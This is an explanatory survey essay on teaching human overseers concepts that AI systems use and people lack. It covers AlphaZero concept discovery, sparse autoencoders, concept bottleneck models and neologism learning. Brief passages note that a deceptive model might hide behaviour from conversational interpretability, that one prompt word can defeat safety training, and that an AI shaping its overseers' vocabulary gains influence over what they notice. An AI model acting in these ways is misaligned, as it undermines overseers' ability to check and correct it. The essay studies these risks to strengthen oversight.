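# AI tutoring and interpretability tools as ways to speed up human concept learning

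## What overseers would have to learn, and the two tools meant to help

Human oversight of an AI system means people check what the system plans, produces or does, and correct or stop it when they find something wrong. Oversight is human-legible when these people read a plan, the reasoning behind an answer, or a description of what goes on inside the model, in terms they understand, and judge it on its merits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes legibility from auditability. An AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, is auditable if someone can reconstruct its actions, and legible if the people who run it, use it or are affected by it can understand how it arrived at those actions.

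As AI systems improve, more of their judgements may rest on concepts that no human overseer understands. One proposed remedy is to use AI to teach overseers these concepts. Whether that can work depends on how fast people can learn them and whether learning them helps people judge the AI better.

### Why a missing concept blocks a check

A concept here is a reusable unit of knowledge that lets its holder sort cases or solve tasks, including new ones. Someone who has memorised ten pictures of herons but can't recognise a heron in an eleventh does not have the concept of a heron. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) also treats a concept as a unit of knowledge.

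The offside rule in football is an everyday example. Roughly, a player is offside if, when a teammate plays the ball, they are in the opponents' half and nearer the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. A spectator who has never learned the rule can see the assistant referee raise the flag, and could write down the position of every player on the pitch, but still could not say whether the flag was right. Waiting for the video review would help, but the spectator would be relying on someone else's judgement. Ten minutes of explanation from a friend would probably be enough for the spectator to check the next call alone.

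There was no such friend in the case of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go built by the AI company DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes its two neural networks, one that selects moves and one that predicts the winner. The program learned first from thousands of expert human games and then by playing against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first took its now famous 37th move in the second game for a mistake, and that a hundred or so moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

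The commentators knew the rules and could see every stone, but they seem to have lacked a way of looking at the position that made sense of the move. The result of the game eventually vindicated AlphaGo, but an overseer often has to approve or refuse a plan before its result is known.

The rarity of move 37 is not in itself evidence of an alien concept, since Google gives the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which won him that game. AlphaGo also searched possible continuations, so move 37 may owe as much to calculation as to any reusable idea. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, say only that AlphaGo may have had a general concept behind the move, and that people have yet to understand it.

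### Two overlapping sets

AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports a conference talk in which Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictured the concepts humans have and the concepts machines have as two overlapping sets, H and M. Some concepts lie only in H, and others, written M − H, lie only in M. Kim placed move 37 in M − H and described the goal as a shared language that would enlarge the overlap.

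H covers humanity as a whole, so an individual overseer may lack a concept that is in H. That overseer is no better off than the Go commentators were, but can learn the concept much more easily, because someone else can teach it or has written it down. The only possible source for a machine-only concept is the machine.

The overlap is also less tidy than the drawing. Hewitt and colleagues expect that concepts that look shared, such as whether a text is positive or negative, would differ between people and models on close inspection. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human chess concepts inside a model that plays at grandmaster level. In the early layers, which process the position first, they could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, accuracy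 fell to between 50% and 65%. This is consistent with the model drifting away from human concepts as it works towards a move, but it does not prove that something equally reusable replaces them.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between M and H could well narrow while machines are catching up with people but should widen once machines pass them, since people by definition do not yet know how to do what only the machine can do. Others think M and H may merge as models grow, because models trained on more human text have become easier to talk to. The widening gap is a forecast, but it seems the safer assumption for anyone planning oversight, because preparing for a gap that never opens does less harm than facing one unprepared. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim concluded that people have to expand what they know in order to communicate with machines at all.

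### What legibility costs

Overseers could instead make an AI legible by requiring it to work only with concepts in H. The AI would then lose whatever part of its skill depends on other concepts. Researchers have measured this loss in one family of image classifiers.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks that work in two steps. The first step turns a photograph into scores for concepts that people chose in advance, such as the colour of a bird's breast. The second predicts the species from those scores alone. A person can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see whether the answer changes. In the 2020 tests, these models were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that restricting the prediction to these scores often lowers accuracy.

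The model's accuracy depends heavily on how many concepts it has to work with. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on photographs of birds and of other animals, first with a full list of human concepts and then with most of the list removed. The table gives the share of photographs each model classified correctly.

| Photographs | Human concepts on the list | Model limited to the list | Unconstrained model |
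|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 | 69.6% | 68.6% |
| Birds | 22 | 47.9% | 64.8% |
| Animals | 85 | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Animals | 9 | 68.2% | 92.5% |

The animal classifier loses less than one percentage point of accuracy with 85 concepts but 24 points with nine. Marcou and colleagues also gave a simple classifier the true values of the nine concepts, which ruled out errors in reading the photographs, and it still reached only 76.2%. Most of the loss on the animals therefore comes from using so few concepts. On the birds, the same check with 22 concepts gave 84.9%, far above the restricted model's 47.9%, so much of the loss there comes from errors in identifying the concepts in the photographs.

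The loss from legibility therefore depends on whether overseers can extend their concept vocabulary. A concept vocabulary is the set of concepts a person or group can think and talk with. If it is fixed, overseers lose whatever the missing concepts were worth, and the loss grows as AI comes to rely on more of them. They can recover part of that loss by learning if the vocabulary is extensible. The experiment shows how valuable a larger vocabulary can be, but not whether people can acquire the concepts that only machines have. All 85 animal concepts were already human ones, so nobody had to learn anything for them to go back on the list.

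Engineers can also let extra information bypass the human concepts. Marcou and colleagues added 20 variables with no assigned human meaning, which raised accuracy with nine animal concepts to about 92%. But the model may then stop relying on the concepts people can read. When they used 500 such variables on the birds without any countermeasure, correcting the human concepts barely changed the model's accuracy. Adding a training penalty restored the effect of corrections, though people still cannot read the extra variables.

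Language models show a related loss. In an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, a model trained to give checkable solutions to school mathematics problems got 60% right, while a model trained only to be correct got 80%. Kirchner's group called the difference the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided it by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in checkable form. In their smaller setup, the solver scored 57.0% and the pair 56.9%. But the checker was another model, they ran no test with people, and they required the rewritten solution to match the original only in its final answer. School mathematics also lies well inside H, so people already have the concepts needed to express the solutions. Rewriting could hardly help if a solution depended on a concept people lack.

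Weaker evidence suggests that more capable models explain themselves less well even without any such constraint. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave small models the start of a stronger model's written reasoning and recorded how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 open models, the more accurate ones tended to produce less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was modest (−0.39) and there were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate and also the most helpful. The readers were again models, so the result applies to human readers only by analogy.

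### What each tool supplies

If the vocabulary is to grow, someone has to find the new concepts and someone has to teach them.

Interpretability tools are meant to find the concepts overseers would have to learn. They read what a model represents or computes from its internal activity, the numbers that pass through the network while it works. AIhub describes one such tool from Kim's research, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. Researchers run pictures of striped things through an image model and find the direction in its internal activity that corresponds to stripes, called a concept vector. They can then test whether the model's answer "zebra" is sensitive to that direction. This method begins with a human concept and looks for its counterpart in the machine, so it explores the overlap of H and M. To reach M − H, researchers have to start with what the machine represents, as they have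 done with the chess system AlphaZero.

An AI tutor is an AI system set up to teach a person rather than do the task for them. Most of what a tutor might teach, such as fractions or French, is already in H. Success at teaching these subjects is useful evidence about teaching in general, but little evidence about teaching concepts that have no textbook and no human expert to correct the lesson. The interpretability tool has the opposite limitation, because its output may be a long list of numbers, and people can't learn a concept just by looking at such a list.

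Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose combining tutoring and interpretability in a conversation. In agentic interpretability, a language model tracks what the user knows and uses this to help the user understand the model. In one of their imagined cases, a chess system works out which ideas a player has mastered and then sets puzzles slightly beyond them. They concede that a conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model. They think "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internals without relying on its cooperation, may be better suited to high-stakes safety work.

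All this is a proposal with hypothetical examples, and there is some reason to doubt the tools it would build on. *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors*, a short project note, says its author had just tested whether interpretability methods improve the joint performance of people and AI on a task, and had concluded that "they aren't very useful". The note treats teaching as a separate use, still to be explored. That distinction is fair, because an explanation can teach a person something without improving the decision at hand, though only testing the person would show whether it had.

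### How to read a test of teaching

The most trustworthy test is a randomized trial, in which researchers assign learners by chance to an AI tutor or to an alternative such as a textbook or an ordinary class. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in ability and motivation, so a clear difference at the end is probably due to the teaching. The choice of alternative matters because an AI tutor can outperform no teaching much more easily than it can outperform a good teacher.

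A learning gain is a learner's score after teaching minus their score before it. Suppose a tutored group and a comparison group both start with an average of 40 points out of 100. The tutored group ends at 62, a gain of 22, and the comparison group ends at 56, a gain of 16. The tutor accounts for 6 of the 22 points, because the comparison group gained 16 without it.

Six points may be a lot on one test and very little on another. An effect size puts results on a common scale by dividing the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. If final scores have a standard deviation of 15, the effect size is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4. If the scores are also bell-shaped, the average tutored learner would do better than about 66% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the effect were zero. With a standard deviation of 30, the same six points would give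 an effect size of 0.2. A trial on very similar learners can therefore produce a larger effect size than a trial on a mixed class, even though the tutor added the same number of points. An effect size also doesn't show how long the learning took, so 0.4 after an hour looks the same as 0.4 after a school year, even though the learners improved much faster in the first case.

The kind of test matters as much as the score. In an unaided test, the learner works without AI help; otherwise a high score may show only that the AI is good at the task. Retention is how much of the learning remains after a delay. If the tutored group above had fallen from 62 to 51 a month later, it would have kept half its gain. Transfer is applying what was learned to new kinds of problems. A spectator who learned offside from clips of simple passes and can then rule on a deflection or a rebound off the post has shown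 transfer. Overseers badly need transfer because the plan that most needs checking may be unlike anything in the lessons.

### From a machine's concept to a better overseer

Researchers first have to find a concept that the AI uses and people lack. They then have to express it in a form people can understand, such as a word or a set of examples. Next, a person or an AI tutor has to teach it. Finally, the learner has to show in a test that they judge the AI's work better than before, which is harder than passing a quiz on the concept. If each step worked for four in five concepts, independently of the others, only about two in five would make it through all four.

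Two further conditions apply to the concepts as a whole. First, people have to learn fast enough to keep pace with the AI, which will go on acquiring concepts while they study the old ones. Some argue that human science is too slow for this. Second, people have to keep control over which concepts they learn, because an AI that chooses its overseers' vocabulary has some influence over what they can notice. In the abstract of the 2022 ICLR talk *Beyond interpretability*, Kim expected that a language for learning from AI "will also shape us and future AI".

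## Finding concepts that an AI uses and people lack

Researchers can find the direction that represents stripes in an image model because they have striped pictures to give the model. They can't pick out examples of a concept that people lack, so to find one they need other evidence of when the model is using it.

One of the most complete attempts used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (journal version 2025, preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans lack, using AlphaZero's choices between lines of play instead of labelled examples.

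### From a choice of moves to a vector

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to play out many possible continuations and chooses the one it rates best. Researchers can then compare the chosen continuation with a worse one that the search also explored.

Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains why the search chose one line over another. The chosen line may increase something, such as the activity of White's pieces, or prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. When it prevents something, the concept is weaker along the chosen line than along the worse one. Some choices are arbitrary, so the researchers ignore pairs of lines that the search rated about equally and explored about equally often.

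They also wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, since early ones were more likely to be simple. They took two versions of the program, 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, and kept only positions where the two chose different moves. At that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% on average against the weaker one, so a fairly small improvement in skill had changed the move in these positions.

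For each candidate concept, they then solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t ≤ T and every j ≤ J

- v is the concept vector, a list with one number for each unit in the layer of the network under study.
- ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of those numbers, ignoring minus signs. Making it small tends to push most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple.
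- z⁺(t) is the layer's activity t moves into the chosen line, and T is the length of that line.
- z⁻(t, j) is the activity t moves into a worse line that leaves the chosen one at move j. J is the latest such departure, usually T − 5, so that every worse line runs for long enough.
- v · z means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. This is the position's score on the concept.

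The solution is the simplest vector that gives the chosen line a score at least as high as each worse line's at every step. For a concept that the chosen line prevents, the inequality reverses. As written, the problem also has a useless solution, a vector of zeros, which gives every line the same score. A working version must require a minimum difference, which the example below sets at 1.

Suppose the layer has only two units, there is one worse line, and both lines last two moves. After the first move, the activity is (3, 1) on the chosen line and (1, 2) on the worse one. After the second, it is (4, 2) and (2, 1). The vector (0, 1) fails after the first move, where the chosen line scores 1 and the worse line scores 2. The vector (1, 1) works, with scores of 4 against 3 and then 6 against 3, but its entries add up to 2. The vector (0.5, 0) also works, with 1.5 against 0.5 and then 2 against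 1, and its entries add up to 0.5. No smaller vector works, because the two inequalities require the first entry to be at least 0.5. The candidate concept is therefore whatever the first unit tracks.

The real layers are much larger. One of the two that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 units. Comparing a ten-move line with five worse ones would give only about 50 inequalities, which a great many vectors could satisfy. Adding more worse lines leaves fewer possible vectors, but a solution may still reflect something peculiar to one position.

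Schut and colleagues picked the layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They passed positions from both through the network and counted the independent directions in the resulting activity, a number called the rank. The rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games in layer 19, and 6,771 and 6,544 in layer 23, which is used to choose moves. AlphaZero's positions were not more varied to begin with, since their rank before any processing was 728, compared with 730 for the human ones. Schut and colleagues take the gap within the network as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones. This evidence is fairly weak because the gaps are only about 5% and 3%, and an extra direction need not be a useful concept.

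### Discarding most of the candidates

Many of the vectors the search produces represent a familiar idea or nothing that can be reused. Schut and colleagues therefore require that a concept can be taught to another network. For each candidate, they look for other positions in which the same vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a worse one at every step. They call these positions prototypes.

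The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that understands chess but seems to lack the concept. A version counts as lacking the concept if it agrees with the final version about the best move on fewer than 20% of the test positions, and the student is the latest version that does. Selecting the student this way removed 97.6% of the candidates.

They then train the student to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and test it on others. The student learns faster from the prototypes than from ordinary positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reaches a level that would have taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training by self-play.

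The student trained on prototypes also did better on ordinary positions than the student trained on ordinary positions. This suggests the prototypes are good training material for chess in general. The test does rule out memorisation, but this result weakens the inference that the student learned one particular concept.

The novelty filter asks whether AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do. From each set of games, Schut and colleagues extract k basis directions, a small stock of vectors that they can combine to rebuild others. They rebuild the concept vector as closely as possible from the human stock, then from AlphaZero's, and measure the squared error each time:

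novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

With two units again, suppose k is 1, the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). The human direction can reproduce the 0.6 but not the 0.8, leaving an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's direction leaves 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28, so the concept passes for this k. It must pass for every k they try. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one. Of every 1,000 original candidates, no more than about 18 would pass both.

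In one prototype of a surviving concept, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would capture with a rook to continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

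A chess player would know every word in that description. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it applies to which positions, because it did not learn human habits about what matters where. A new rule for when to apply old ideas can still be a concept in the sense used here, since it helps whoever learns it solve new cases. But it is a more modest discovery than an idea unrelated to any that people already have.

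### What the filters assume

The procedure assumes that concepts are linear, meaning that each one corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) states the underlying hypothesis that a network's internal activity can be written as a weighted sum of vectors. Schut and colleagues call their assumption strong but cite many studies in which it has worked. They acknowledge that they may miss concepts stored in other ways, and that a plan may involve several concepts while their method looks for only one.

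Finding some concepts that only the AI uses does not guarantee that the remaining ones are harmless or rare. This is a bigger problem for people overseeing the AI than for people who only want to learn from it, since a learner who misses a concept loses only the chance to learn it.

The teachability filter also relies on the assumption that people can learn any concept a network can learn from examples. This is doubtful, partly because the student is an earlier version of the teacher and already represents chess in much the same way. It is also trained on each prototype dozens of times, with AlphaZero's probabilities for all the possible moves, whereas a person gets a handful of examples and has to work out what they have in common. But people can reason about an example and ask questions, so the filter may discard concepts they could learn. Grandmasters who later studied 13 of the surviving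 concepts improved on eight, which suggests that passing the filter helps but doesn't guarantee that people can learn a concept.

The novelty filter has a different weakness, because it uses human games as a stand-in for what people know. A grandmaster may know an idea well but avoid it because it is too risky in a timed game against a human opponent. Such an idea would be rare in human games and could pass as new. Asking strong players whether they recognise the idea would be a useful extra check. Some of the grandmasters did describe moves as new or unnatural, but they were judging particular moves, and the concept behind them is harder to recognise.

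### Where human concepts fade

Schut and colleagues concentrated on the later layers partly because these tend to hold more complex concepts. A study of fading chess concepts by Lomasov and colleagues gives some further reason to look there. They examined a model with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays without search. They used 1,500 positions that experts had labelled with strategic themes, and focused on six of those themes, including knight outposts and open files. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell whether a theme was present from the model's activity in layers 2, 5, 10 and 15.

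All three kinds of probe became less accurate in the deeper layers. One of them could detect nonlinear patterns, so the linear assumption does not obviously explain the drop. But that probe was the least accurate overall, and 1,500 positions may be too few to train it.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. The best probe's accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% in ordinary chess to 72.4% in Chess960. A probe that seems to detect a human concept may therefore be detecting something that merely accompanies it in familiar positions.

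They conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. A more ordinary explanation is also possible. The last layers have to produce a move, and once the model has used the fact that a knight has an outpost, it may not need to keep that fact in readable form.

Other work has found human concepts still present in a network's late layers. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open program that follows AlphaZero's approach. They split its activity into simpler components and wrote explicit chess rules to check what each one responds to. One component in layer 13 marks squares where the player's own queen or rook could give check, and its rule held for 64.5% of its activations. Another, in layer 14, is active when the program rates a position as nearly won, and its rule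 held for 89.9%.

Three chess players also rated components from 1 to 5 on how consistently each responded to one thing. One type of component averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the network's ordinary units. The two studies used different models, and Lin and colleagues' rules mostly describe immediate tactics, while Lomasov's group looked at strategy, so both results may be right. Lin and colleagues list a selection of components they could interpret, so it is unclear how many late components no player could describe. A layer where human concepts fade is still a sensible place to search for concepts people lack.

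### Sparse autoencoders

In chess, the search ranks one line of play above another, but models of text or DNA usually come with no such ranking. The most common tool for these models is the sparse autoencoder, which is closely related to the method Lin and colleagues used. It produces a long list of candidate concepts without needing better and worse cases to compare.

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so reading units one by one tells researchers little. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the model's activity as a list in which nearly every entry is zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the usual form. Call the model's activity x, a list of D numbers. The autoencoder converts x into z, a list of M numbers, where M can be larger than D, and keeps only the K largest. It then tries to rebuild x from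 those few:

x̂ = Wz + b

W holds one direction for each entry in z, and b is a fixed offset. Training minimises the squared error between x̂ and x. An older version does not fix how many entries of z are nonzero. Its training also penalises ‖z‖₁, the measure of size that Schut and colleagues minimised.

The method relies on each sentence containing only a few of the vast number of concepts found in a library. If the autoencoder is limited to a few entries per sentence, each entry, which researchers call a feature, tends to specialise. One feature in a language model responds to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish.

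Features come without names. To label one, researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate the feature strongly and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. They then have a language model mark where the proposed concept appears in other texts, and measure how well the marks match the feature's activity.

Sparse autoencoders have disappointed some of their early supporters. Peng and colleagues review a comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the autoencoders' features did no better than those that used the model's activity directly. In another comparison, asking a model to mention a topic worked better than turning up the matching feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give the method lower priority.

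Peng and colleagues answer that the researchers in these tests already knew which concept they wanted. They think the autoencoder has an advantage when nobody knows the concept in advance, such as when researchers ask what makes people click on a headline. The argument is persuasive partly because errors matter less for such questions. Once researchers get an idea from a feature, they can test it directly on the data without relying on the feature.

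*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025) describes a method for finding which themes in news headlines and US congressional speeches predict outcomes such as clicks or the speaker's party. The method trains an autoencoder on numerical summaries of the texts, selects the features that predict the outcome, and has a language model describe each one. On real data, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods. These findings are correlations, so they don't show that adding a theme to a headline would bring more clicks.

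This work needs careful statistics because there are so many features to test. If researchers tested 10,000 irrelevant features at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 would look significant by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues for pairing automatic hypothesis generation with formal tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses.

People learned a correlation from this work, which didn't require a new concept. The themes that autoencoders found in the headlines and speeches include protest, economic inequality and criticism of Congress for doing nothing. Peng and colleagues say that an "unknown" concept is one the researcher could not have named as the answer in advance. The researcher may understand it well once it appears, as with surprise in headlines. In the terms used here, these concepts are in H.

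The labelling step also makes machine-only concepts harder to find. A language model describes a feature in existing words, and the feature scores well only if those words predict its activity. A feature that tracks something people have no words for would tend to score badly, and researchers who keep only the well-explained features would discard it. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving their concepts unnamed and choosing them with a novelty test.

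### Markers from biological models

Biology looks like a better place to find new concepts, because models of DNA and proteins learn from data that nobody can read fluently. But *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) observes that researchers test most scientific models on how well they predict and seldom look for new concepts in them.

The clearest medical case comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. Its *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes a study of Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model built by the company Prima Mente. Pleiades learned from human DNA, including short fragments that circulate in the blood, and from methylation, the chemical marks that help control genes. Prima Mente used it to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease with blood samples from 81 people,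 about half of whom had a diagnosis.

Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and traced which features the classifier depended on. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, since earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

They then tested the idea without the large model. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the training data. They built a simple classifier from these 11 and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

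The classifier based on fragment length had an AUROC of 0.78, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen person without the disease. Guessing would give 0.5. With only 25 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95. Similar classifiers that used methylation or the cell types the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54, but their intervals are as wide and overlap with that of fragment length, so the study does not establish that fragment length is the better marker. Combining all three gave 0.84.

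A test on people with Parkinson's disease gave 0.51. Goodfire says this may mean the marker is specific to Alzheimer's, but the original study included too few of these patients to settle the question. Fragment length may also differ between the groups for a reason unrelated to the disease, such as how a clinic handled the blood. Goodfire acknowledges this and says that showing a biological mechanism would take further experiments. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model, but the evidence so far supports calling it a promising lead.

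Fragment length was not a new concept either. Biologists already knew why certain lengths are common. A fragment of 167 base pairs, for instance, is the DNA wrapped around one protein spool plus a short linking piece. Cancer researchers were already using fragment patterns for early detection. The team learned a new correlation between a known quantity and a disease, so they knew which of many possible signals to examine next.

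The case also shows what a search for straight directions can miss. Fragment length follows a U-shaped curve in the activity of Pleiades, and the nine features responded to length with different degrees of precision. Someone who inspected only one feature would have seen only part of this representation. Fragment length was easy to recognise because biologists already measure it, but a curved concept with no human name would be much harder to identify from its separate features.

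Other biological work is further from producing a tested marker. Goodfire's second medical example offers interpretable predictions for 4.2 million gene variants in the public database ClinVar. It reports leading accuracy at judging whether variants cause disease, based on 839,000 of them, which confirms the quality of the predictions but does not identify a concept that geneticists lacked. Peng and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used autoencoders on protein models and found features that predict how well a protein withstands heat. These features gave biologists hypotheses about structure that still need laboratory tests. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software toolkit for DNA models, includes a sparse autoencoder but describes it as an initial step, not yet a validated tool for biological discovery.

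Labelling features is a particular obstacle in this field. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, where the examples that activate a feature most strongly mean little to a person looking at them. Its method for picking out features that are likely to be interpretable needs about 4.4 times fewer evaluations for each one, but recovers only a little over half of them. The paper also warns that the usual score mixes up how interpretable a feature is with how well a language model writes explanations. A feature with a poor score may be noise, a familiar concept that the language model described badly, or something people have no words for.

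## Putting a machine's concept into words

A concept vector from AlphaZero can be a list of 16,384 numbers, and the features a sparse autoencoder finds have no names. A person can't learn anything from either until someone expresses it in another form.

Researchers can convey a model's concept by showing examples, describing it in existing words, coining a new word, or having the model explain it in conversation. Examples leave the learner to work out what they have in common, and several concepts may fit the same few examples. A description can use only ideas the learner already has. A new word needs examples or a description to give it meaning. Conversation works only if the model can explain the concept and does so.

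### Whether existing words are enough

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can't understand AI with the words they have now. They treat interpretability as a problem of communication between people and AI systems, which categorize the world differently. When chess grandmasters discuss a game, they use words such as "fork" and "pin", which players developed over many games and discussions. Without those words, they would have to explain each idea every time. Hewitt and colleagues expect people who study AlphaZero to need a similar vocabulary.

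A good word also has a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues see the same two extremes in AI research. Tracing every calculation in a network gives more detail than anyone can use, and testing only its outputs gives too little detail to predict what it will do next.

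Hewitt and colleagues' most convincing point is that an old word can make a machine's concept seem more familiar than it is. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call what it tracks sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet described.

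They answer several objections, including that the gap will close as models grow. They reply that it should widen once machines surpass people. They add that one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response or defeat its safety training, and that people still can't reason about why. This second reply is weaker, because such failures may be defects that engineers will remove rather than signs of a lasting difference in concepts.

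The more serious objection is that people often extend what they know by combining existing words, so a long description should be enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may have a description, though it could be long and cumbersome. They reply that lacking a short word stifles communication. People without a word for "house" would have to describe one each time and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

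A name for a single, isolated concept is mainly a convenience. Someone who hears "offside" for the first time learns nothing from the word, because everything they need is in the explanation and the clips. Hewitt and colleagues themselves point out that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

Names matter more when concepts build on one another. Suppose a basic concept takes 50 words to define, and each later definition also takes 50 words, three of which are names of concepts from the level below. Someone who had to replace every name with its full definition would need 197 words at the second level, 638 at the third and 1,961 at the fourth. Few people could keep that in mind while checking a plan. Names probably let people learn a good deal more in practice, even though they wouldn't expand what someone with unlimited time and memory could learn.

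### Adding one word to a model

A neologism is a new word for a concept that existing words don't capture. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to add one to a trained language model. The model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called its embedding. The researchers added one new token and trained only its embedding, so the model behaves as before whenever the new word is absent.

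To give the word a meaning, they took 700 questions on varied subjects and added a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. They paired each question with responses that showed the concept, such as single-sentence replies, and with the model's usual responses. Training then solves this problem:

minimise the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻), changing only e

- e is the embedding of the new word.
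- x is a question that includes the new word.
- y⁺ is a response that shows the concept, and y⁻ is the model's usual response.
- L is a penalty that shrinks as y⁺ becomes more probable, both in itself and compared with y⁻.

The researchers ask the model what the word means without ever giving it a definition. They either request synonyms or ask twelve open questions, and a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condenses the answers to those questions into one description.

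The model's answer could be invented, so the researchers check it with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description, and measure whether the responses change in the same way. The score is the share of the gap that the replacement closes between the model's usual responses and the training responses:

gap closed = (new score − usual score) ÷ (training score − usual score)

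For single-sentence answers, the usual responses averaged 42.9 sentences and the training responses averaged 1.2, so a prompt that brought the average down to about 22 would close half the gap. The table gives results for seven concepts in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. A figure above 100% means the responses went beyond the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
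|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, a long description in ordinary English did nearly as well as the new word, and much better than any single synonym. This is evidence that long descriptions can convey most of a concept, though only for readers that are language models. All seven were concepts that people already have, so a suitable description was bound to exist.

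The description still failed for the word "like". In the training responses, 9% of the words were "like", compared with 0.3% normally, and the model copied this habit well. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini's summary reflected how often Gemma used "like" in its answers, rather than any description of the habit. If so, Gemma's own description contributed little even to the 32%. A model can therefore act on a concept it fails to describe, even when a person could describe it in one short sentence.

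The 127% result for wrong answers has a different weakness. The description told the model to reply with random words, unfinished sentences and misspellings. Such replies are certainly wrong, so they scored higher than the training examples. But an overseer relying on this description would look for gibberish and could miss a fluent, confident error. The test measures only whether a description moves one score, so a description can pass it and still mislead a person.

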